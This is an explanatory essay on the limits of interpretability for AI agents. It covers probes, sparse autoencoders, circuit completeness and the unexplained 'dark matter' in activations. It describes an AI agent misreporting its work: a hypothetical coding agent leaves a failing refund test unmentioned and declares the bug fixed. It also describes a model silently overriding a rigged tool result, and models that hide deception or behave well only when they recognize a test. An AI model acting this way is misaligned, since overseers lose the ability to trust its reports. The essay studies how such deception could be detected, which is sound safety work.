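# Whether interpretability can keep pace with AI systems that gain tools, memory and actions, and what incomplete inspection leaves unknown

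## What interpretability examines, and what changes when a model becomes an agent

Interpretability is the study of an AI model's internal computation to explain or predict what the model does. The field exists because developers write the procedure by which a neural network learns, but the learning produces billions of numbers that nobody chose or can read as rules. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say this leaves an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They think the gap matters for safety because the standard measures, such as training on human feedback and testing with hostile prompts, work on behavior alone. A model could behave well in training and testing while pursuing some other goal.

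*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as tighter control. A method can therefore meet this definition by serving one practical goal, even if it falls far short of predicting everything the network will do.

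### Weights, tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each identified by a number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers learned during training that stay the same from one prompt to the next.

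The computation runs through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long, and that list is the activation. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token by itself. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives the update rule. With x for one token's list as it arrives at a layer, it comes to:

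x′ = x + attention(x)

next x = x′ + feedforward(x′)

This shorthand leaves out that the attention term also draws on the lists for earlier tokens. Both blocks add to the list without overwriting it, so the activation at any depth is a running total of what the earlier layers contributed. Researchers call this total the residual stream.

The weights implement algorithms that transform activations step by step into an output. Most of the methods below read activations, which, unlike the weights, exist only when the model processes a particular input.

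Activations are hard to interpret because they are unlabeled numbers. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time often doesn't show what the network represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) summarizes a common hypothesis that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by storing those properties as overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers call this superposition. A property represented in activations is called a feature, and it usually takes the form of a direction. If "this text is in French" is a feature, the activation points further along that direction when the text is French.

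### Four ways to read a model

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property, chosen by the inspector, from a model's activations. The inspector collects texts with and without the property, runs the model over both, and fits the classifier to the activations at one layer. In the simplest version, the classifier is a single list of weights w. Its score is the average of w · x over all the tokens, where x is a token's activations, plus a constant, and the inspector sets a threshold for raising an alarm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as a language model given the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on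 long ones. Google has since put such probes into its public Gemini models. When a probe fires, it shows that the information is in the activations but not that the model uses it, because a probe detects a correlation.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. An encoder gives each feature a strength, usually zero, and a decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training balances accurate rebuilding against using few features. After training, a person or another model labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. This produces a list of the labeled features active at a given token. Google has released such autoencoders for its whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters,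 as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes. The list is incomplete. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), standard autoencoders with 64 active features left 12–33% of the variance unexplained once the researchers set aside a single dominant direction.

A circuit is a traced path of causally linked features that gives an account of how the model produced one behavior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates components, the places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables the model uses. A circuit connects features through components. Every component adds to the same running total, so each can influence any later one, and the web of possible connections is enormous. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as the sparse part of that web responsible for a given behavior,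 so the account does not extend to the model's other behaviors.

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in sentences an inspector can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses a pair of models built from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The paper's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect rebuilding.

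That objective doesn't require the text to be true, so the researchers checked it in other ways. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the line break already mentioned "rabbit". They edited the description to talk about a mouse, converted both versions back to activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at that point. The model then changed its rhyme to fit the edit about half the time. This is decent evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the edit failed often enough that the result should be treated with caution. The descriptions also contain invented details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text, and the researchers advise reading them for recurring themes.

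In one of their cases, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict. Someone reading only the transcript can see this but can only guess why. The natural language descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A circuit traced through sparse autoencoder features supported this. An "ends in 91" feature, computed while the model read the question, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. This is a single transcript, and the trace estimates causal effects from gradients, but two methods that work differently supported the same explanation.

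### The agent loop

An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, memory and an environment it can change. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. According to UT Austin's course slides *Coding agent fundamentals*, at each step the model selects the next action, the harness checks and routes it, and the operating system or an outside service carries it out. The model only produces text, so nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool.

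Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, and with memory added the steps are these:

1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request and the history so far.
2. The harness or the agent retrieves stored memory and adds it.
3. The model computes over all of this and produces either a final message or a request for a tool.
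4. If the output is a tool request, the harness executes it, for instance by running a command or editing a file.
5. The harness appends the result to the context.
6. The agent may write something to memory.
7. The loop starts again, and it ends when the model produces a message to the user with no tool request in it.

A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and Anthropic has described coding sessions that ran for several hours without supervision. Long runs overflow the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. The harness then compacts the history by replacing it with something shorter. In Codex, the replacement includes an encrypted item that users cannot read.

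Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put the loop into symbols. Let s be the state of the environment, o what the agent observes of it, M the memory and Q the task. At each step:

- retrieved memory: m = R(M, o, Q)
- action: a = π(o, m, Q)
- next state of the environment: s′, drawn from Ψ(s, a)
- next state of memory: M′ = E(F(M, φ))

Here R retrieves memories, F turns φ (tool outputs, reasoning and feedback) into candidate memories, and E merges these into the store, dropping or reconciling entries. The trajectory is the full sequence of inputs, outputs, tool results and memory changes in one run.

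The weights are part of π, the rule that produces actions, and are also used in R, F and E when the model itself searches or writes its memory. They stay fixed until the developer retrains or replaces the model, but everything else in those four lines can differ between one step and the next. The context grows, tool results depend on the state of another machine, and other people edit the same repository. Memory can change even while the agent is idle. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process, called dreaming, that reviews past sessions and rewrites an agent's stored memories without retraining the model.

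An agent's behavior also depends on its harness. The UT Austin slides cite a test by the software company LangChain in which a better harness raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex on 89 command-line tasks from 52.8 to 66.5. Much of the gain came from requiring the agent to check its work before declaring itself finished. Two agents with identical weights can therefore behave quite differently, which is one basis for the claim that agents are harder to examine fully than models.

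### A coding agent and a bug report

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a coding agent maintains a company's billing program. It receives a bug report that customers who double-click the "Pay" button pay twice. The agent starts a new session, and its only record of earlier ones is a notes file it wrote last week. One line is a reminder that the refund test sometimes fails because of a clock problem and is safe to ignore.

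The agent reads the report and the notes, finds the payment code and changes it so that a second click within a few seconds has no effect. It runs the tests, and two fail. It fixes the cause of one failure but leaves the other, the refund test, alone. It then saves the change to the repository and reports that the bug is fixed. The refund test may have failed because of the clock, as before, or because the new code blocks legitimate refunds.

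An inspector who wants to know what went on could look in five places.

- The activations, for every token at every layer, which require access to the weights. The baseline tool in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reads one token position at one layer. If the run came to 50,000 tokens and each description took 200, reading a single layer throughout would produce ten million tokens of description.
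- The written reasoning, meaning the text the model produces before an answer or action. It might mention the note about the clock, or it might skip the refund test without comment. Codex passes reasoning back to the user's machine as a short summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.
- The tool calls and their results: each command, each file the agent opened, the output of the tests. The hosted service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps these in an append-only log outside the context window, so they survive when the harness trims the context.
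- The notes file. Real agents keep such files. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the coding agent Claude Code writes its own notes as plain text that people can read, edit or delete, and each session begins by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file. Longer notes sit in separate files that the agent opens when needed. The file would show the line about the clock, though not necessarily the failures that led the agent to write it.
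- The final change, as a line-by-line comparison of the repository before and after. The UT Austin slides tell students to read this alongside the test output before accepting that the work is done.

These places provide evidence about different things. The final change can show whether refunds still work, but not whether the model registered that the failure might be new and left it anyway. That question is about internal computation, and the activations might help answer it if the inspector picks the right tokens and has a method for detecting the right property.

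Suppose the inspector checks all five, as far as time and access allow, and finds nothing wrong. Two questions remain for any agent of this kind. The first is how much of the system anyone can examine, counting the weights, the memory, the tools and the thousands of steps in a long run. The second is what the inspector may conclude about the activations nobody read and about next month's sessions, when the notes file will be longer and the repository will have changed.

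## The difference between partial and total understanding

What an inspector can conclude from a clean inspection of the billing agent depends on the claim. "This model represents that it is being tested" is an existential claim, so one confirmed instance proves it. "This model never deceives its users" is a universal claim, which a single confirmed deception refutes. A thousand honest sessions don't prove it, because the model could deceive a user in the next one. Proving it requires an argument that covers every possible session.

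Partial understanding is a correct account of some of a model's mechanisms on some of its inputs. It can support existential claims and refute universal ones. Total understanding covers every mechanism and every input in the range of the claim. "The agent reported every test that failed yesterday" is a universal claim, but it covers one short list, so anyone can check it by comparing the test log with the report. The claim that an agent never deceives is harder to check because it also covers sessions that haven't happened yet.

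An inspector could study how the agent handled the refund test it left failing by training a probe for "this failure is new". The probe might fire while the model reads the test output. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations might also change the agent's final message, which originally left out the refund test, so that it mentions the test as a known clock problem. Together, these results would be decent evidence that the model represented the failure as new on this occasion and that this affected the report. The inspector could be right about this while knowing almost nothing about the rest of the network.

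If the probe doesn't fire, the inspector can conclude much less. The model may represent novelty at another layer, along a direction the probe never learned, or only when the test involves larger sums. To claim that the agent never conceals a failed test, the inspector would have to rule out all of these possibilities and do the same for every notes file the agent might write later.

Existential claims can go wrong too, because several explanations often fit the same result. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Researchers in David Bau's group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the stored fact had changed. But such an edit can also make a model answer "Rome" to a prompt that mentions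 the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born. Nanda thinks the edit left the old fact in place and overrode it with a stronger one. The edit's effect on related answers therefore did not establish that the researchers had replaced what the model knew.

### Enumerative safety

An inspector who already knows what to look for needs only existential claims, which state that a network contains a particular thing. In *Interpretability*, part of a 2021 call for research proposals, Chris Olah divided the possible safety failures of neural networks into known and unknown problems. He hoped that reverse-engineering networks would let auditors catch problems nobody had anticipated. To do that, an auditor has to be able to say that the network contains nothing beyond what has already been found.

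*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, studied when superposition appears in tiny networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers had chosen. The paper argued that a method for listing every feature in a real model would let an auditor make claims about every basic unit of its computation, including that the model contains no circuits of certain kinds. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, connected this to claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training, whereas machine learning usually deals in averages over a known distribution of inputs. Olah described the idea as vague and highly speculative.

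The attraction is easiest to see by counting. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens, so checking the inputs one by one is hopeless. A model might have only millions of features, and if every computation it can perform uses those features, an auditor could cover all inputs by going through the parts. People now call this hope enumerative safety. It rests on three premises:

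- The list is complete.
- Each label correctly describes its feature on every input, including inputs the labeler never saw.
- Harmful behavior shows up in single features, and never only in combinations of harmless ones.

In a network without superposition, an auditor could easily achieve completeness by going through the neurons. With superposition, the feature directions overlap, so nobody can remove one feature without disturbing others. The toy networks could be pushed into a regime with no superposition. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper treats this as grounds for hope, though it expects large language models to lose a lot of performance that way. Rare features are also hard to find. The paper notes that language models know about several of its researchers, although their names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens. An autoencoder would encounter such a feature fewer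 than ten times in a sample of ten million tokens, and a trigger for some hidden behavior could be rarer still.

Current lists of features are plainly incomplete, since standard sparse autoencoders leave so much variance unexplained. Even with better autoencoders, there would be a logical difficulty, because calling a list complete is a universal claim that no feature is missing. The researchers could check that claim in the toy networks because they had chosen the features themselves, but nobody has a known set of features to check against in a real model.

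The labels have a different weakness. They are based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. In the toy networks, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from the primary feature, so a label based on them would look right but fail on weaker activations. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper notes that researchers had seen the same pattern in the neurons of real language models. Features from a sparse autoencoder should mix fewer meanings than raw neurons do, but an auditor who wants to make a universal claim needs the label to hold at every activation strength.

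Probes can mislead in a similar way. Olah describes an image model that has a dog-head detector in one layer and separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before it. A probe trained on the earlier layer will find a "dog head" signal because those parts together predict dog heads very well, even though that layer may have no dog-head detector.

The premise about single features looks the weakest. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper that proposed enumeration partly acknowledges this in a footnote, which says that finding no "deceptive behavior" feature isn't quite what an auditor wants, because any model that represents the world must also represent bad behavior. An agent that reviews payments, for example, needs some representation of fraud. The footnote suggests making a subtler claim instead, that the deception features take no part in certain circuits.

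*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay critical of the whole program, goes further and argues that a feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognizes guns. The capacities that worry people, such as hacking or awareness of one's own situation, are high-level abilities with many ordinary ingredients, such as the date, the location and what the user currently needs. The essay adds that part of the reasoning can sit outside the network, as when a system follows a recipe book. Similarly, a harmless rule like "follow your notes" can combine with one bad line in the billing agent's notes file to produce behavior that no list of features would reveal.

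Combinations of features are hard to audit because there are so many. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and far more triples. Olah would reply that features seem to come in families that vary along a few dimensions, such as "token X in language Y", so a person might understand the list by its structure, as one understands a large database. Such families exist in vision models, and there are hints of them in language models. Whether dangerous combinations would fit this structure is an open question.

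Knowing what a model contains is also different from knowing what it would do. The essay quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model need not have a plan for seizing power if it has never met an opportunity to do so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. An inspector who looked for a plan beforehand would correctly find none, but the model might still act on an opportunity when one came.

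The footnote's revised claim, that deception features stay out of certain circuits, avoids some of these objections. But it requires complete circuits as well as a complete list of features, and circuits have their own completeness problem.

### Faithful explanations that leave something out

The standard tests for a circuit come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues examined how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They traced the behavior to 26 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

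To test a circuit, the researchers knock out parts of the network by replacing their outputs with averages taken over similar sentences with unrelated names. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average margin by which the correct name's score exceeds the other name's. F(C) is the margin with everything outside C knocked out, and C∖K means C with the parts in K knocked out too. The criteria are:

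- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C, so the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same damage.
- Minimality: for every part v of C there is some K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so each part does some work.

Completeness is there because of redundancy. Imagine a model that flags a duplicate payment by either of two routes. Route A compares order numbers, route B compares the amount and the time, and either is sufficient. Someone finds route A and offers it as the explanation. Scoring 1 for a correct flag and 0 for a miss gives this:

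| Knocked out | Whole model | Explanation (route A only) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Route A | 1 | 0 |

The explanation in the top row is perfectly faithful, but the bottom row shows that it is incomplete, because the model carries on through a route that the explanation doesn't contain.

Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, expecting the behavior to collapse, but the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers added the eight strongest to the circuit as backup name movers.

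Even with the backups included, the circuit passed only the easier tests. Its margin was 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, which made it 87% faithful. Completeness is much harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit looked complete when the researchers chose subsets at random or knocked out one class of heads at a time. When they searched for subsets that would make it fail, they found some with a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the original margin. Whether the circuit looked complete therefore depended on how hard they searched for failures. An inspector who samples an agent's activations at random should expect to miss failures in the same way.

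Backups are easy to miss because they can be undetectable while the model is intact. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measurement of that single component in the intact model: its activation, its gradient and the effect of knocking it out alone. The difference appears only once the primary parts are removed. In their version of the GPT-2 experiment, removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

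The method measures each head's knockout effect twice, with the primary heads present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the primary circuit cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, where incompleteness is the difference between how the circuit and the model respond to losing the name movers. But the inspector has to supply the right primary heads. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking did worse than chance. The method would therefore not help someone who had not already found the primary heads.

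Faithfulness scores have weaknesses too. A knockout replaces signals from the rest of the model with artificial ones, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that a circuit can score well because it happens to suit those replacements. The paper compares circuits of equal size and describes cases where the more faithful one does worse on behavior that wasn't used to select them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same three criteria to how models learn a labeling rule from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin. The final set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, even though a circuit is meant to reproduce the model, and the paper acknowledges that its account is no longer a sparse circuit.

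Partial explanations can still be useful. Knowing that GPT-2 relies on detecting duplicates, Wang and colleagues wrote passages in which both names appear twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admit that someone could have found these passages without knowing the circuit. Still, the incomplete explanation correctly predicted that some passages would make the model fail, which is an existential claim.

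### What a clean inspection is worth

Nanda once hoped that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards, but in 2025 he argued publicly against that hope. His central argument is that interpretability may well turn up evidence that a model is deceptive, but failing to find such evidence is weak grounds for thinking the model honest, since the inspector may have missed it. Tools have errors, labels can be wrong, and nobody knows what fraction of a model one would have to understand before a lack of such evidence became reassuring. Wiblin suggested to him that if researchers understood 90% of what goes on in a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team has since given up full reverse-engineering as its goal.

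There is an argument that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough. Researchers could build a reduced model from only the part they understand and run that instead. This would remove any deceptive circuit in the other 0.1%, and if the reduced model still worked well, it could supervise other models or help researchers understand the remainder.

One objection is that nobody is close to this point. The GPT-2 circuit reproduces 87% of one score, on one sentence pattern, in a very small model. A deeper objection is that the reduced model could contain things its builders never understood. When a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, it passes along the exact strength of every feature, and those numbers may carry information that the labels don't describe. Models also seem to have many special cases and half-learned heuristics alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Each heuristic might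 make sense alone, but the combination might do something nobody expected. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that a demanding skill like sustained deception would belong to the cleaner mechanisms.

The argument works if "understood" means that the builders can predict what the reduced model will do on any input. But then they have total understanding of a smaller system, so the proposal doesn't show that partial understanding is enough. With a weaker meaning, such as "reproduces 99.9% of the activations' variance", the conclusion doesn't follow.

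How weak the evidence from a clean inspection is can be worked out with Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability, before inspection, that the agent has some hidden deceptive behavior. Let d be the detection rate, meaning the chance of an alarm if the behavior exists, and f the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. After a clean inspection:

P(deceptive | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

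With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this gives:

| Before inspection | After a clean result, d = 50% | After a clean result, d = 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 34% | 1.0% |

If an inspection detects 50% of faults, a clean result roughly halves a small suspicion. An alarm from the same inspection would raise a suspicion of 10% to about 85%, so a mediocre tool can be quite informative when it finds something and much less informative when it doesn't. At a detection rate of 99%, a clean result is strong evidence, even though it falls short of proof. The argument that clean results mean little therefore depends on detection rates being low or unknown. Researchers can measure these rates on planted faults, but the results may not carry over to faults that arose on their own.

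Unknown kinds of deception limit what even a very good tool can do. Suppose an inspection catches 99% of the kinds of deception that researchers have studied and none of the others, and that the others make up a fifth of the initial 10% probability of deception. A clean result then leaves a probability of about 2.3%, twenty times the figure in the table. Perfect detection of the familiar kinds would lower it only to 2.2%. The hope of a complete list was attractive because better detection of known problems barely reduces the remaining probability.

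The case for partial understanding doesn't require any single tool to be highly reliable. Nanda told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI with even medium reliability would be incredibly helpful, as one safeguard among several. Internal evidence is useful because its errors can differ from those of behavioral tests. For example, a model that recognizes a test may behave well during it, but a probe might detect that recognition.

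Suppose behavioral tests and internal inspection each miss half of all deceptive agents, and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an agent has a 10% chance of being deceptive, one clean result lowers that to about 5.3%. A second clean result lowers it to about 2.8% if the two methods' errors are independent, but leaves it at 5.3% if both methods miss exactly the same agents and raise the same false alarms. Independence is easily lost, for example when an inspector reads activations only for sessions whose transcripts already look odd. That inspector will miss the agents whose behavior looks normal, which are the ones the behavioral tests missed. Olah raises a related concern about using AI systems to do the interpreting. If auditors depend on a model they can't fully trust, interpretability may fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

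## How much of a single model remains unexplained

Current methods leave part of a model's computation unexplained, even when the model answers a single prompt without tools or memory. The size of that part depends on the measure. Some researchers measure variance in the activations, some measure damage to the model's predictions, and others count the prompts for which they found an explanation that satisfied them. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

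### Variance and loss

The usual score for a sparse autoencoder is the fraction of variance unexplained. Let x be the activation at one token, x̂ the version the autoencoder rebuilds, and x̄ the average activation. Over a large sample of tokens:

fraction of variance unexplained = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a list. A score of 0 means the autoencoder rebuilds its input perfectly, and a score of 1 means it does no better than guessing the average every time.

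Researchers can also test how the missing part affects the model's predictions. They replace the activation at one layer with the rebuilt one, let the later layers compute as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts text, using cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 40% gives 0.92, so a lower loss is better.

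Papers often turn the damage into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with the activation removed − loss with it rebuilt) / (loss with the activation removed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the rebuilt activation raises it to 2.2. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 12, the autoencoder has recovered 98% of the loss relative to that baseline. If substituting the average activation gives a loss of 6, the same autoencoder has recovered 95% relative to that baseline. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, that published scores use both baselines. Readers therefore can't compare the scores directly.

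Both percentages are also less impressive than they sound. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a model predict about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The last improvements in loss are small and take a lot of computing power, so a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Nanda agreed with the point but replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into computing power, so the estimate is rough.

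Variance and loss are not interchangeable, because variance weights a direction by how far activations spread along it, while loss depends on what the later layers do with it. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no effect on the output after the first token of the text. An autoencoder trained to rebuild activations used 593 features for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

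A small share of a representation's variance can also affect a model's answers more than the rest does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified, for every token in the vocabulary, the direction that makes a model more likely to produce that token now or later. They split vectors that represent concepts into a part built from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The 16-direction part held a median of 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to name a member of some category. When they replaced the 16-direction part with that of another concept, the other concept became one of the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, this happened in 5% of trials.

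This result partly follows from the method, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on output words. It also comes from Anthropic's own models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. Still, a method that explained 93% of the variance in those vectors could have missed the part that mattered most for this task.

### The published figures

Shi and colleagues collected the main published figures for what methods leave over:

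| Model | What the researchers measured | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Variance in activations | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Variance in activations | 18.6%, plus a part that shrinks as the list of features grows |
| An 18-layer language model | Influence along traced paths from prompt to prediction | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts without a satisfying explanation | About three quarters |

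Nobody knows how to convert one measure of how much is explained into another. A method could reconstruct 80% of the variance and still not explain any prompt satisfactorily, because the missing 20% might include a step that every explanation needs.

The Gemma figure comes from a curve fitted to autoencoders of different sizes. With n features, the fraction of variance unexplained is about 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317). That gives 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million, so using 64 times as many features reduces the unexplained variance by less than a third. If the trend continued, the fraction would never fall below 18.6%, however many features were added. But this floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes measured, and it applies to this way of building autoencoders, so it doesn't prove that 18.6% of the variance is impossible to explain.

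### Dark matter

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This is the error vector e = x − x̂, where x is the activation and x̂ is the reconstruction. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined how much of this error they could predict using only linear functions of the activation.

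They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each because autoencoders rebuild those unusually well. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their formulas on 150,000 and tested them on the rest. There were two predictions:

- The size of the error: ‖e‖² ≈ a · x + constant. This explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in error size, depending on the autoencoder.
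- The error vector itself: e ≈ Bx + constant, where B is a matrix. This explained between 15% and 72%.

The paper reports that a simple formula can predict, from an activation, over 90% of the norm of the autoencoder's error and about half of the error vector itself. The norm measures how badly the autoencoder will do on that activation. The partial predictability of the vector suggests that the autoencoder mostly fails to learn whole groups of directions.

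Larger autoencoders also failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small autoencoder's error on a token by a constant predicted a much larger one's error on that token quite well. An inspector who switches to a larger autoencoder should therefore expect somewhat less error on every token, with the largest errors still on the same tokens.

Engels and colleagues then separated the error into the part their linear formula predicted and the part it didn't. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, larger autoencoders reduced the predictable part but left the unpredicted part about the same size. New autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the unpredicted part, compared with 54% when trained on the predictable part, and the features they found in the unpredicted part were harder to interpret. Giving the original autoencoders more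 computation to choose the best features for each activation barely reduced the unpredicted error. Using features from earlier parts of the network reduced it more. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to their size.

Later work has kept the finding but narrowed its interpretation. Shi and colleagues note that "about half" is an unweighted average over the coordinates of the error vector, so the predictable share of the total error could be quite different if a few coordinates hold most of it. Predictable error also isn't necessarily interpretable. Small values spread over every direction would be easy to predict from the activation but would contain no feature that a person could label.

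The survey lists several possible ingredients of dark matter, including:

- rare features that the autoencoder never learned;
- dense structure, which a method that allows only a few active features has to leave out;
- curved representations, such as a circle for the days of the week, which straight directions approximate piece by piece;
- plain fitting errors, such as a training penalty that makes every feature's strength too low.

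Nobody has measured how much each source contributes to the unexplained part of a model. Some sources would shrink with better training, while others would need a different kind of explanation. Researchers do know that models use the unexplained part. In one circuit study in the survey, deleting the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the behavior that the circuit was supposed to explain.

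### Doubts about the explained part

Variance explained can also overstate what an inspector knows. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", and the second is present only when the first is. One autoencoder learns both directions and activates two features on "short". Another can represent "short" with a single feature that points along the sum of the two directions. The second autoencoder reconstructs the activation equally well with fewer active features, so it scores better in training, but its "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short".

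Shi and colleagues prove that this effect, known as absorption, can occur while the fraction of variance unexplained stays at exactly zero. It also occurs in Gemma 2 2B, where researchers found a feature that fired on words beginning with S but not on "short". Switching off a separate feature for "short" lowered the margin of the correct first letter by more than 6, while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. Someone monitoring the S feature would have concluded that the model wasn't representing the first letter of "short".

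A good score on tests of feature labels is also little evidence that an autoencoder has found the variables the model uses. One common test measures how well a language model can predict from a label when the feature will fire. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 on it, while autoencoders with some weights frozen at their random starting values, or held close to them, scored 0.87. Training made more difference on other tests, especially one that used features to control a known circuit.

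### Descriptions in words

Natural language autoencoders leave a different kind of remainder. A verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h, and a reconstructor uses the description to produce R(z), an approximation of h. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − R(z)‖². The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and is trained by reinforcement learning to favor those that lead to the best reconstruction.

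Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both halves on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because a verbalizer that started as a plain copy of the model had never received an activation as input and wrote nonsense. This training alone brought the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to the final 0.6 to 0.8. Descriptions of up to 500 tokens therefore still leave between a fifth and two fifths of the variance unexplained. The researchers also scaled every activation to the same length before training, so these scores don't measure anything a model might encode in the length.

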